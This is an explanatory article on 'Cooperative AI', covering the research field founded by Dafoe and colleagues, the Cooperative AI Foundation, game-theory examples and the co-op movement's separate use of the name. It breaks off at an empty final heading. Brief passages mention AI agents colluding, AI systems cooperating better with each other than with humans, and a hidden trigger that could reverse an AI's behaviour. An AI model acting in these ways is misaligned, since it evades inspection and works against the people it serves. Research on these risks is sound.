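# Cooperative AI as a community: its origins, organisations, conferences and influence

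## What does "Cooperative AI" mean, and who uses the name?

"Cooperative AI" is the name of both a research field and a goal pursued by part of the cooperative movement. The research field studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how AI can help people cooperate among themselves. Its researchers mostly focus on how AI agents behave towards others. The cooperative movement consists of member-owned enterprises, such as credit unions and worker-owned firms, together with their federations and their allies in unions, universities and activist groups. Some people in the movement want communities to own and govern AI the way members own and govern a co-op, and they held a conference called Cooperative AI in Istanbul in November 2025.

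### The research field

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that named the field, defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "find ways to improve their joint welfare". Dafoe and colleagues wanted a narrow definition because they feared the term would otherwise absorb neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy and beneficial AI.

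The field studies cooperation problems, in which several parties could all do better by acting jointly but have reasons not to. In a traffic example from Dafoe and colleagues, one car needs to cross several busy lanes, and a second car would make room if the first could credibly commit to keep moving rather than settle in front of it. Without that commitment, the second car closes the gap. Their larger example is pandemic preparation, where every country gains if all share data and supplies, but each comes under pressure to break the agreement once a crisis starts.

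Game theorists reduce such problems to small tables of payoffs, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and the other player gains 2. If neither cooperates, each has 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
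|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

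Now suppose the players are AI purchasing agents working for two rival shops. Each agent has records of which suppliers deliver late. If an agent shares its records, its shop loses an advantage worth 1 and the rival shop gains 2. Two agents that work correctly and serve their own shops faithfully will therefore both withhold their records, and both shops will buy from bad suppliers they could have avoided.

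The two agents form a multi-agent system, which means several AI agents acting in one environment, whether one party or many run them. The example shows why the field treats its subject as separate from alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as the people it works for intend. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each agent with its own principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its machine, and say Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, between several principals whose wishes all count. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, similarly warn that competent personal assistants built on large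 language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can produce poor results for everyone when each acts rationally for its own user.

Whether current models play this way depends on the test. Tewolde and colleagues tested six LLMs on four games of this general kind. In the plain one-shot versions, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it used extended reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes LLMs as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference may be partly due to the age of the models, since Tewolde and colleagues cite work in which earlier LLMs were more forgiving than people in repeated play. Instructions probably matter too. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, so their result shows how a model plays on behalf of a self-interested owner. The same model might behave differently without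 that instruction.

Much of the field's work consists of looking for changes to a situation that make cooperation worth choosing. The same table can show how some of them work:

- **A contract.** Suppose the two shops agree that whoever defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. The lone cooperator now ends with 2 and the lone defector with 1. Cooperating pays 2 whatever the other side does, defecting pays 1, and the dilemma is gone.
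- **A mediator.** Both agents may hand their decision to a third party with a published rule: cooperate if both have delegated, defect if only one has. An agent that delegates risks nothing, because the mediator will never cooperate with someone who stayed outside.
- **Repetition.** Suppose there is a chance *p* of another round after each round, and each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − *p*) in expectation. Defecting at once is worth 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*), that is, 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation does at least as well once *p* reaches one half.

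In theory, all three work even for players who care only about themselves. Tewolde and colleagues found in experiments that contracts and mediation worked best between capable models, and that cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when agents kept meeting new partners.

Cooperative intelligence is the field's name for an agent's ability to reach jointly beneficial outcomes with others. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the UK charity that funds and organises much of the research field, writes in *What is Cooperative AI?* that the field aims to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". CAIF describes cooperative intelligence on its website as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that defining those skills fully will take more research. A CAIF employee wrote in *Cooperative AI: three things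 that confused me as a beginner* that people in the field had no single agreed definition of cooperative AI itself. In the employee's preferred account, a cooperatively intelligent agent achieves its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner, so an agent that gives everything away does not qualify.

Dafoe and colleagues break the skill down into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. The CAIF employee first thought the list sounded dangerous, which is reasonable because an agent can use its understanding of a partner to manipulate them, and can commit to threats as well as promises. CAIF therefore aims for differential progress, which means making faster progress on skills that raise everyone's welfare than on skills that are equally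 useful for deceit or coercion. It is an open question how far anyone can separate the two in practice.

### The older technical use

In much technical writing, "cooperative" agents are agents that share one reward, so whatever is good for one is equally good for the others. Robots that move stock around one company's warehouse are a typical case. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the word this way, for LLM agents that work as a team to maximise their joint welfare. Its example is a system in which "worker" agents each read a segment of a long text and a "manager" agent combines their output.

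No one in such a team has a motive to defect, so the prisoner's dilemma cannot arise, but the team can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which in their set-up meant yielding to emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the conflict between the rules was deliberate, but it isolates coordination failure well because both drivers had the same goal of letting the ambulance through.

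The research field includes this case but concentrates on mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash, as the two shops' interests do. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains this focus in *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its online course, by saying that most real interactions are of this kind and that companies already have a commercial incentive to make agents work well in teams. A paper on "cooperative multi-agent learning" may therefore have little to do with the research field's central problem, and it normally has nothing to do with co-ops.

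### The cooperative movement

A cooperative, or co-op, is an enterprise that its members own and govern. The members may be its workers, its customers, or the farmers who sell through it. Each member normally has one vote, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company have votes in proportion to their shares.

If one investor holds 60 of a delivery firm's 100 voting shares and 40 drivers hold one each, the investor can pass a proposal to let an algorithm set the drivers' pay by 60 votes to 40, even if every driver objects. If the same 41 people ran the firm as a co-op, the proposal would fail by 40 votes to 1, because the investor would have only one vote even after putting in just as much money.

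The rule protects only members. If the co-op hired another hundred drivers without making them members, those drivers would have no say over the algorithm. This happens in practice, as Trebor Scholz of The New School in New York and Stefano Tortorici of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Italy, who convened the Istanbul conference, acknowledge in *Cooperative AI?*, their essay on AI and co-ops. They note that most of the workforce of Mondragon, the Basque network they call the world's best-known, remains outside its cooperative structure.

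A platform cooperative is an online platform organised as a co-op. The workers or users who depend on it own it and vote on how it runs, including its fees and use of data. For example, musicians and record labels own Subvert, which its founders designed as an alternative to the music shop Bandcamp. Scholz and Tortorici also point to CoopCycle, a worker-owned alternative to the commercial delivery apps.

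In the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Reflections on the Cooperative AI Conference*, Scholz writes that the convenors define Cooperative AI as AI that "structurally strengthens cooperation", as distinct from AI that co-ops merely use, such as a chatbot licensed from a large technology company. He describes Cooperative AI as co-ownership of the system's data, computing power, governance and purpose.

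Scholz and Tortorici give Transkribus, a tool that reads handwriting, as an example of an existing AI cooperative. Librarians, archivists, historians and technologists develop it together through a co-op called READ-COOP. But Scholz and Tortorici concede that advanced AI takes computing power, money and skilled staff on a scale that few co-ops can reach, which makes co-ownership of the computing power the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The conference programme went beyond this strict definition. Its organiser, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC), a research and organising network at The New School, also included the question of how AI could streamline the running of existing co-ops.

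### The two uses side by side

The two organisations also involve different people. CAIF's trustees and advisers are mostly AI researchers at universities and at companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. PCC aimed its conference at researchers as well as co-op members, labour organisers, technologists, policymakers, artists and lawyers.

| | Research field | Cooperative movement |
|---|---|---|
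| **Problem** | AI agents and people miss outcomes that would be better for all of them | A few companies own AI and decide whom it serves |
| **Remedy** | Agents with better cooperative skills, and rules or tools that make cooperation worthwhile | Ownership and democratic control by workers, users and communities |
| **Typical member** | A researcher in machine learning or game theory | A co-op member, organiser or scholar of co-ops |
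| **Main organisation** | Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) | Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC) |

An AI system can meet one definition and not the other. The research field would count a large corporation's negotiating agent as a success if it reliably found deals that benefit both sides, because the field's definition doesn't depend on who owns the agent. Scholz and Tortorici would consider the same agent corporate AI. Transkribus can read old letters without dealing with another agent, so it meets only their definition, which depends on who controls the system.

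The definitions can also overlap. Dafoe and colleagues include in their field tools that help people cooperate, such as algorithms for group decision-making. If the members of a co-op built and owned such a tool and used it to make better decisions, both communities could fairly call it Cooperative AI.

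## How did the research field begin?

The field took its name from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues finished in December 2020. Nearly everything they wanted to study already had a literature, produced by separate communities that each had their own reasons for caring about cooperation.

### Work before the name

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton explained how cooperation can survive among self-interested players who meet repeatedly. The best-known strategy from that work is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The player therefore punishes a defection at once and forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again, and the strategy is simple enough for an opponent to work out.

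Computer scientists came to cooperative AI through research on multi-agent systems. In the 1970s and 1980s they mostly simulated groups of agents, and from the 1990s they also designed agents for auctions, negotiation and disaster response. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued that her colleagues should study agents whose interests partly clash as well as teams with a shared goal, and should work with other disciplines to do it. Dafoe and colleagues made much the same case in 2020 and credited her with it.

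Machine learning researchers concentrated instead on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Many of the most celebrated game-playing programs play such games, from backgammon in the 1990s to Go, poker and StarCraft in the 2010s. With two players, these games give the players no reason to cooperate. They are convenient to study because each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result however the opponent plays, and a computer can find it quickly in games of modest size.

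Specialists in human-machine interaction studied cooperation, usually where both parties want the same thing. In an assistance game, for instance, a machine tries to help a person whose goals it must learn from the person's actions. Cooperation isn't easy even when goals are shared. For example, driverless cars that coped well with one another struggled with human drivers, who inch forward at junctions to assert themselves.

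A smaller group of writers took up cooperation because they feared conflict between powerful AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda on avoiding such conflict that draws on international relations and behavioural economics as well as machine learning. The centre works to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the preface, it says that strategic threats could be a main source of such suffering and cites the Cold War as a precedent.

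Commitment is central to this way of thinking. In a comment on the version that bears the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, one of the agenda's authors illustrated it with preventive war. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 to A. In a few years its chance will drop to 30%, and B will then be able to insist on at least 60, which leaves A with 40 at most. A permanent deal that gave A 65 and B 35 would be better for both than fighting now. But B can't commit to keeping that deal once it is stronger, so A attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

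Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked more broadly how technical AI research could reduce threats to humanity's survival. Dafoe and colleagues cite ARCHES as a safety agenda that partly emphasises cooperation, but the first draft of their own paper dates from August 2019, ten months before ARCHES came out, so they didn't start from it. They also mention a November 2020 white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, which was written for similar reasons but dealt mostly with cooperation between people and machines. Several groups had evidently reached similar conclusions at about the same time.

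### The founding paper

Allan Dafoe, the lead author, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. He told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had earlier studied great-power politics and peace, which helps to explain why the paper has so much about war and treaties. The seven other authors all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and one of them, Kate Larson, also had a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The group prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

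Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had given too much attention to pure conflict. Thore Graepel, one of the co-authors from DeepMind, had himself worked on a zero-sum game as a contributor to the Go program AlphaGo (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). Dafoe and colleagues point out that if two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the players share some interest in the vast majority of them. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces.

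They also counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests coincided, conflicted or did some of each. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They acknowledge that the keywords are only a rough proxy, but sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

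The paper sorts opportunities for cooperation along several dimensions. One is how far the parties' interests coincide, from complete agreement to complete conflict. Another is whether the parties are people, machines or organisations, which cooperate in different ways. A third is whether the perspective is the individual's or the planner's. In road traffic, an engineer taking the individual's perspective might build a car that merges better, while one taking the planner's might work out a congestion charge that makes all drivers better off. The last dimension, scope, concerns the boundaries between this field and related ones.

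"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" deals mostly with four capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It introduces them through a series of small games, in which each new game presents a problem that the previous capability is not enough to solve.

Understanding comes first. Two researchers, here called Ruth and Carl, each choose topic X or topic Y. Carl prefers X. Ruth has no preference but wants to work on the same topic as Carl.

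| | Carl picks X | Carl picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth picks X** | Ruth gets 1, Carl gets 1 | Ruth gets −0.1, Carl gets 0 |
| **Ruth picks Y** | Ruth gets 0, Carl gets 0.5 | Ruth gets 1, Carl gets 0 |

Carl does better with X whatever Ruth does. If Ruth knows this, she picks X and each gets 1. If she doesn't, and thinks the chance that Carl will pick X is below about 52%, her best choice is Y. She then gets nothing and Carl gets half of what he could have had, only because she didn't know his preferences.

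In the Stag Hunt, the players know each other's preferences and can still fail to cooperate. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare is worth 0 whatever the other does. Hunting stag makes sense only for a hunter who is at least 55% sure the other will do the same, so two cautious hunters will settle for hare. Communication solves the problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting stag, so the speaker has no reason to lie.

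Talk is less useful in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each can announce that they will drive straight on and pretend not to have heard the other. If one driver could credibly commit to going straight, the other's only sensible choice would be to swerve. This would prevent the crash, but the outcome would favour the committed driver.

Conditional commitments can be fairer. The paper's example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. American states that join it promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same, so no state has to go first and bear the disadvantage alone.

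Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that make cooperation easier to sustain. In file-sharing networks, users at first refused to share with people who didn't share back. Designers later built this norm into the software, which gave slower service to anyone who contributed nothing. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

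One section of the paper covers the harm that cooperative AI could do. Cooperative skills can also serve deceit and coercion, and better cooperation among criminals or price-fixing companies harms everyone else. The paper nevertheless proposes, as a hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit the world. It gives three reasons: cooperation helps those who take part, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both evolution and history.

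The argument about cancelling out is the weakest. It depends on the skills being spread evenly, and its example of deterrence is nuclear weapons, where a single failure could outweigh decades of restraint. Animals are a problem for the argument that cooperation helps those who take part. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that human cooperation had made factory farming possible, Dafoe agreed this was a good example of exclusion. He added that people could end up in a similar position if AI systems cooperated much better with each other than with humans. He still thought the hypothesis was probably true.

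### The *Nature* commentary

In May 2021 *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a four-page commentary in the journal *Nature*, presented the case to a much wider readership. Dafoe, Larson, Graepel and Yoram Bachrach, another of the first paper's DeepMind authors, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Hadfield and Horvitz had advised on that first paper.

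The founding paper was a long technical survey for people in machine learning, but the commentary in *Nature* also invited people from other fields to take part. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the commentary started from the fact that billions of people use AI assistants and recommendation algorithms that have little understanding of humans. It called for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists, among others, and to study cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate. The university's *AI Institute Member, Kate Larson* (2021) adds a comparison with infants, whose brains don't develop fully without social contact.

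In the same piece, the authors announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to help fund the new science they were calling for. It had a first commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, and its prospective trustees included Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz.

The commentary's boldest claim is that cooperative intelligence probably won't emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If it did, a separate field would have much less to do. Dafoe discussed this possibility in the 80,000 Hours interview as the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI means AI with roughly human breadth of ability). He said that if the hypothesis were true, society could concentrate on making AGI safe and leave the cooperation problems for AGI to solve.

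Dafoe gave several reasons for doubt. People understand each other partly because they have similar bodies, upbringings and goals, whereas an AI system's goals might be quite alien. An AI system might also bet a whole company on an even chance of doubling it, which most people would refuse to do. It would have little reason to let a rival in a negotiation inspect its inner workings, and even an open inspection could miss a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour. On the other hand, AI agents may be able to communicate and make binding commitments far faster than people can.

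Dafoe distinguishes a cooperative disposition from cooperative skill, so the friendliness of today's chatbots doesn't show that they cooperate well. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate wants a faithful representative, and a merely nice agent might give too much away. In the CoopEval experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediators worked best between capable models. This suggests that some cooperative skill comes with general ability, provided that someone has supplied the contract or the mediator. The defection in one-shot games reveals little about skill, because defecting is the correct move for a selfish player.

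Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter. He liked its goals and was most hopeful about AI that helps other parties cooperate, because he saw the most room for improvement there. He expected such AI to help with other global problems too, including nuclear war, biological risks and climate change. But he wasn't sure about the commentary's preferred method, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by playing with one another. He thought it might work better to train a large language model (LLM) first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative. He was right to question whether agents trained from scratch in games would remain central, since LLMs have become the usual subjects of the field's experiments. But testing how an LLM behaves is different from training it to cooperate, so those experiments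 don't show that his own proposal would work.

### A new name for old research?

Readers who knew the older literature could object that Dafoe and colleagues had simply relabelled multi-agent research, and much of their paper supports that objection. Each of the four capabilities already had a large literature, the small games come from textbooks, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions Kraus used in 1997 recur in their paper. The citation count supports it too. Only 4% of citations in ordinary multi-agent papers went to pure conflict, so researchers in that field hardly needed to be told to study cooperation, which had been neglected in machine learning instead.

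Dafoe and colleagues reply that shared subject matter is a poor test of whether a field is new. It isn't useful, for example, to call biology applied chemistry. They see a research field as a bet about which conversations will be productive, and they call Cooperative AI an "independent bet" rather than the union of the areas it touches. They thought useful conversations weren't happening because researchers lacked a common problem to guide their work, a shared theory and vocabulary, and deliberate contact between communities. They also wanted a name that stated a social purpose, which "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" do not.

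This reply is fair, but it makes the field's novelty depend on what happened afterwards. The name appealed to at least some readers straight away. In March 2021 Jun Shern wrote on his blog that it brought together his long-standing interests, from multi-agent learning to social good, "under one umbrella". The authors had said that they wanted more than an umbrella term, so his enthusiasm shows that the name was useful, but not that they had achieved their aim.

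There is better evidence of contact between communities. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites Cooperative AI and ARCHES as work that values cooperative AI for reasons other than s-risks, so people with quite different motives could see that they shared a topic. One of the centre's studies, which Shah summarised in the same newsletter, shows what such contact can produce. It combines a machine learning method for inferring goals from behaviour with the ultimatum game from economics, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing.

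Suppose a player always rejects offers below $4. The player may be building a reputation for toughness, or may have committed to never accepting less. Both explanations fit the player's record equally well, however long it is. But in a final, one-off game, a player who only cared about reputation would accept $1, while a committed player would refuse it. An AI agent that mistook commitment for reputation-building would offer $1 and lose the deal. Neither discipline would probably have raised the problem in this form by itself. But the centre already had its own agenda, so the result can't be attributed to the new name.

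*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what the founders had in mind. Its authors include Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, and specialists in complex systems and the evolution of cooperation, such as the ecologist Simon Levin. They write that collective cooperation in complex environments "remains poorly understood", so the conversation between these fields is under way but has not yet produced the unified theory the founders hoped for.

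The field has made partial progress towards a shared vocabulary. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives, and list information asymmetries and commitment problems among the causes. These ideas all appear in the 2020 paper, and the newer report organises them into a scheme for classifying risks. The founders had also called for a technically precise scope, but the CAIF employee who later looked for a single agreed definition did not find one.

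It is harder to judge whether the research itself has changed. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde wants to compare mechanisms such as contracts and mediators systematically to find out when and why each works. This continues the founders' programme on commitment and institutions, but also decades of work in game theory, with LLMs as the players. The LessWrong post *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* criticises experiments of this general type. It proposes that researchers instead find out which properties of agents cause good or bad outcomes and then measure those properties in real systems, because designers and regulators could act on the results. If the criticism is right, part of the field has repeated a familiar experiment on new subjects, which roughly fits the relabelling objection.

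Norman and Hammond, who write that two papers "launched cooperative AI as a field", work for the foundation whose origins they are describing, so independent evidence would carry more weight. Repeating the 2020 citation count on more recent papers would show whether machine learning research has moved away from pure conflict. It would still be hard to tell how much of any change was due to the founders, because the spread of LLM agents has given many researchers a reason to study cooperation whether or not they have read the founding paper.

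## Which organisations make up the research field?

The research field consists mainly of one specialist foundation, company laboratories, university groups, AI safety nonprofits and programmes that train newcomers. Only the foundation and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University have cooperative AI in their names. In the other organisations, only some researchers work on cooperation.

| Type | What it does for the field | Examples |
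|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Pays for research, runs events, writes reports and takes part in policy consultations | Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) |
| Company laboratory | Employs researchers and builds software for experiments | Google DeepMind |
| University group | Develops theory, runs experiments and trains doctoral students | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (Carnegie Mellon), Schwartz Reisman Institute (Toronto), Jakob Foerster's lab (Oxford) |
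| Safety nonprofit | Studies cooperation as part of its work on the dangers of advanced AI | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Training programme | Supports people at the start of a research career | MATS, PIBBSS |

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

CAIF is a charitable company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that many British charities use. Its founders set it up on 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the *Nature* commentary announced it. According to *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the charity's entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, its purposes are to advance education and research on AI, with a focus on cooperative intelligence, and to protect public health and safety by promoting safe uses, development and regulation of AI.

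The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) sets out a long-term mission on its website. It counts as "advanced AI" both today's best systems and the powerful ones it expects in the next 10–20 years. It prioritises improvements over that period, or longer, that would probably not happen without its support.

In its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wrote that advanced agents would become part of society much sooner than people had expected. It added that it might have to change its activities, the kinds of research it favours, and perhaps even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means".

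This is a striking statement from the field's main organisation, but there are good reasons for it. The *Nature* commentary favoured agents that learn by playing games with one another, whereas researchers now mostly experiment with language models. CAIF also has plenty of room to change course, because its governing document defines cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or improving cooperation with other AI systems or with humans. Within that definition, a new chief executive could shift its attention from agents that bargain with each other to tools that help citizens deliberate.

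The trustees appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as CAIF's first chief executive, starting in October 2026. She comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), she spent two years there on strategy while the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She previously worked on road safety in East Africa and helped to launch a cybersecurity programme in New York City. Her career has been in strategy and building organisations, so CAIF will probably continue to rely on its research director, Lewis Hammond, for scientific direction. Hammond was acting executive director while still a doctoral student at Oxford (Foresight Institute, *Lewis Hammond*). He later led the staff jointly with a managing director, David Norman, who has since left.

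CAIF is still a small employer, with an average of three employees in 2022 and six in 2024, according to OpenCharities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, which republishes data from the charity register. CAIF's website names eleven staff, including Norman, and about half have research in their job titles. The staff work remotely from the UK, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, and the charity's registered address in Exeter is its accountants' office.

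The board of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has changed more than its staff list shows. In 2021 CAIF announced five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025 and Donnelly on 6 June 2025, according to Endole's *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, which reproduces company records. Horvitz was still a director that November. By May 2026 the register data listed five trustees, only two of them from the original group. Horvitz was no longer listed, although CAIF's website still shows him as a trustee.

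| Trustee | Joined | Main posts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield (chair) | June 2021 | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Allan Dafoe | June 2021 | Researcher at Google DeepMind, president of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) |
| Audrey Tang | May 2025 | Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador |
| Jesse Clifton | June 2025 | Grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main funder |
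| Thore Graepel | October 2025 | Researcher at Google DeepMind, part-time professor at University College London |

Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair in May 2025, when Tang joined the board. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and helped build Join, a government website where citizens take part in policymaking. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, credit the site with improving access to tax software and revising rules on cancer treatment. They hoped Tang would connect CAIF's academic research with practical uses and guide its work on AI that helps people cooperate.

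Graepel specialises in how agents learn to deal with one another. He leads a team at Google DeepMind on "post-AGI futures", as Norman and Hammond wrote when he joined. His arrival also changed the balance between companies on the board. At the start of 2025, three trustees worked at three different AI companies: Dafoe at Google DeepMind, Amodei at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft. By May 2026, two trustees worked at Google DeepMind and none worked at any other AI company.

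### Company laboratories

Google DeepMind has been the most important company in the field since its researchers co-wrote the founding paper. Besides the two trustees, it employs three of CAIF's seven advisers: Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques, who is also an assistant professor at the University of Washington.

The company also supplies the field with Concordia, software that uses language models to create open-ended worlds resembling tabletop role-playing games. Agents in Concordia describe what they want to do in ordinary language instead of choosing between "cooperate" and "defect" in a payoff table, so they may bargain, make promises or suggest something the experimenters hadn't thought of. This makes the experiments more realistic but harder to score, because researchers have to decide what counts as cooperation in each story.

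DeepMind's researchers also study how AI could help people cooperate. In recent online seminars for the Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, Raphael Köster spoke about using neural networks to model human behaviour when designing a group's rules, and Manon Revel spoke about using AI to improve democratic deliberation.

Other companies have looser ties to CAIF. Noam Brown of OpenAI is an adviser, and Akbir Khan of Anthropic is an affiliate who is also a doctoral student at University College London. These ties are with individual researchers and don't show that either company has a team devoted to cooperative AI.

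### University groups

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon is the clearest example of a university group created for the field. It is headed by Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who also works on ethics. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Swiss nonprofit that had promised CAIF its first funding both contributed to the lab's start-up costs. In its *Announcements*, CAIF says the lab aims to develop a version of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. When the lab began, Conitzer said that independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations but that he expected this to change, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*.

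Game theory may need adapting because AI agents differ from people. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk to the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer (2023) said his lab studies "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which systems reach a result that is bad for them all. He said it also studies how the differences between AI systems and humans might help prevent such outcomes.

One difference is that a company can run exact copies of an agent. Suppose the two rival shops in the prisoner's dilemma use identical purchasing agents that have the same information and respond to it in the same way. The agents will either both share their records or both withhold them, so the shops will get either 2 each or 1 each.

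Decision theorists disagree about whether both agents should share, though it may seem obvious that they should. The argument for withholding is that neither agent's choice causes the other's, and each agent gets 1 more by withholding, whatever the other does. Caspar Oesterheld, FOCAL's former assistant director, has published on problems of this type, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto had a direct link to the field through Hadfield, who gave a CAIF seminar in 2022 as a member of the institute. She has since moved to Johns Hopkins, so the institute's current role is less clear. The university is still connected to the field through Zhijing Jin, who studies whether groups of language-model agents cooperate. Jin also works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany.

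Several groups at Oxford have ties to the field. Jakob Foerster, a CAIF adviser, runs a lab on multi-agent learning, and one of CAIF's first grants paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt to work there. Conitzer has a second post at the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, where he heads technical AI engagement. Chandler Smith, who works at CAIF, is also affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

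### Safety nonprofits and training programmes

Safety nonprofits generally study cooperation because they worry about what could happen if it fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned about conflict between powerful AI systems, had a research group on the causes of conflict. Clifton, the centre's executive director, headed the group. He wanted to use game theory and machine learning to find ways to promote cooperation among AI systems.

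Other safety nonprofits have weaker links with the field. FAR.AI gave Conitzer a platform to explain his work, and Redwood Research hired Oesterheld after he finished his doctorate. He works there on improving how AI models reason when nobody can check the answer, which is a different problem from cooperation. The field therefore trains people for the rest of AI safety as well as recruiting from it.

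CAIF has partnered with MATS and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which support early-career researchers in AI safety and related subjects. Impact Academy India, which runs a course on careers in AI safety, used part of CAIF's online curriculum for a module on cooperative AI. Such partnerships let CAIF reach newcomers without running every programme itself.

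### The same people in several places

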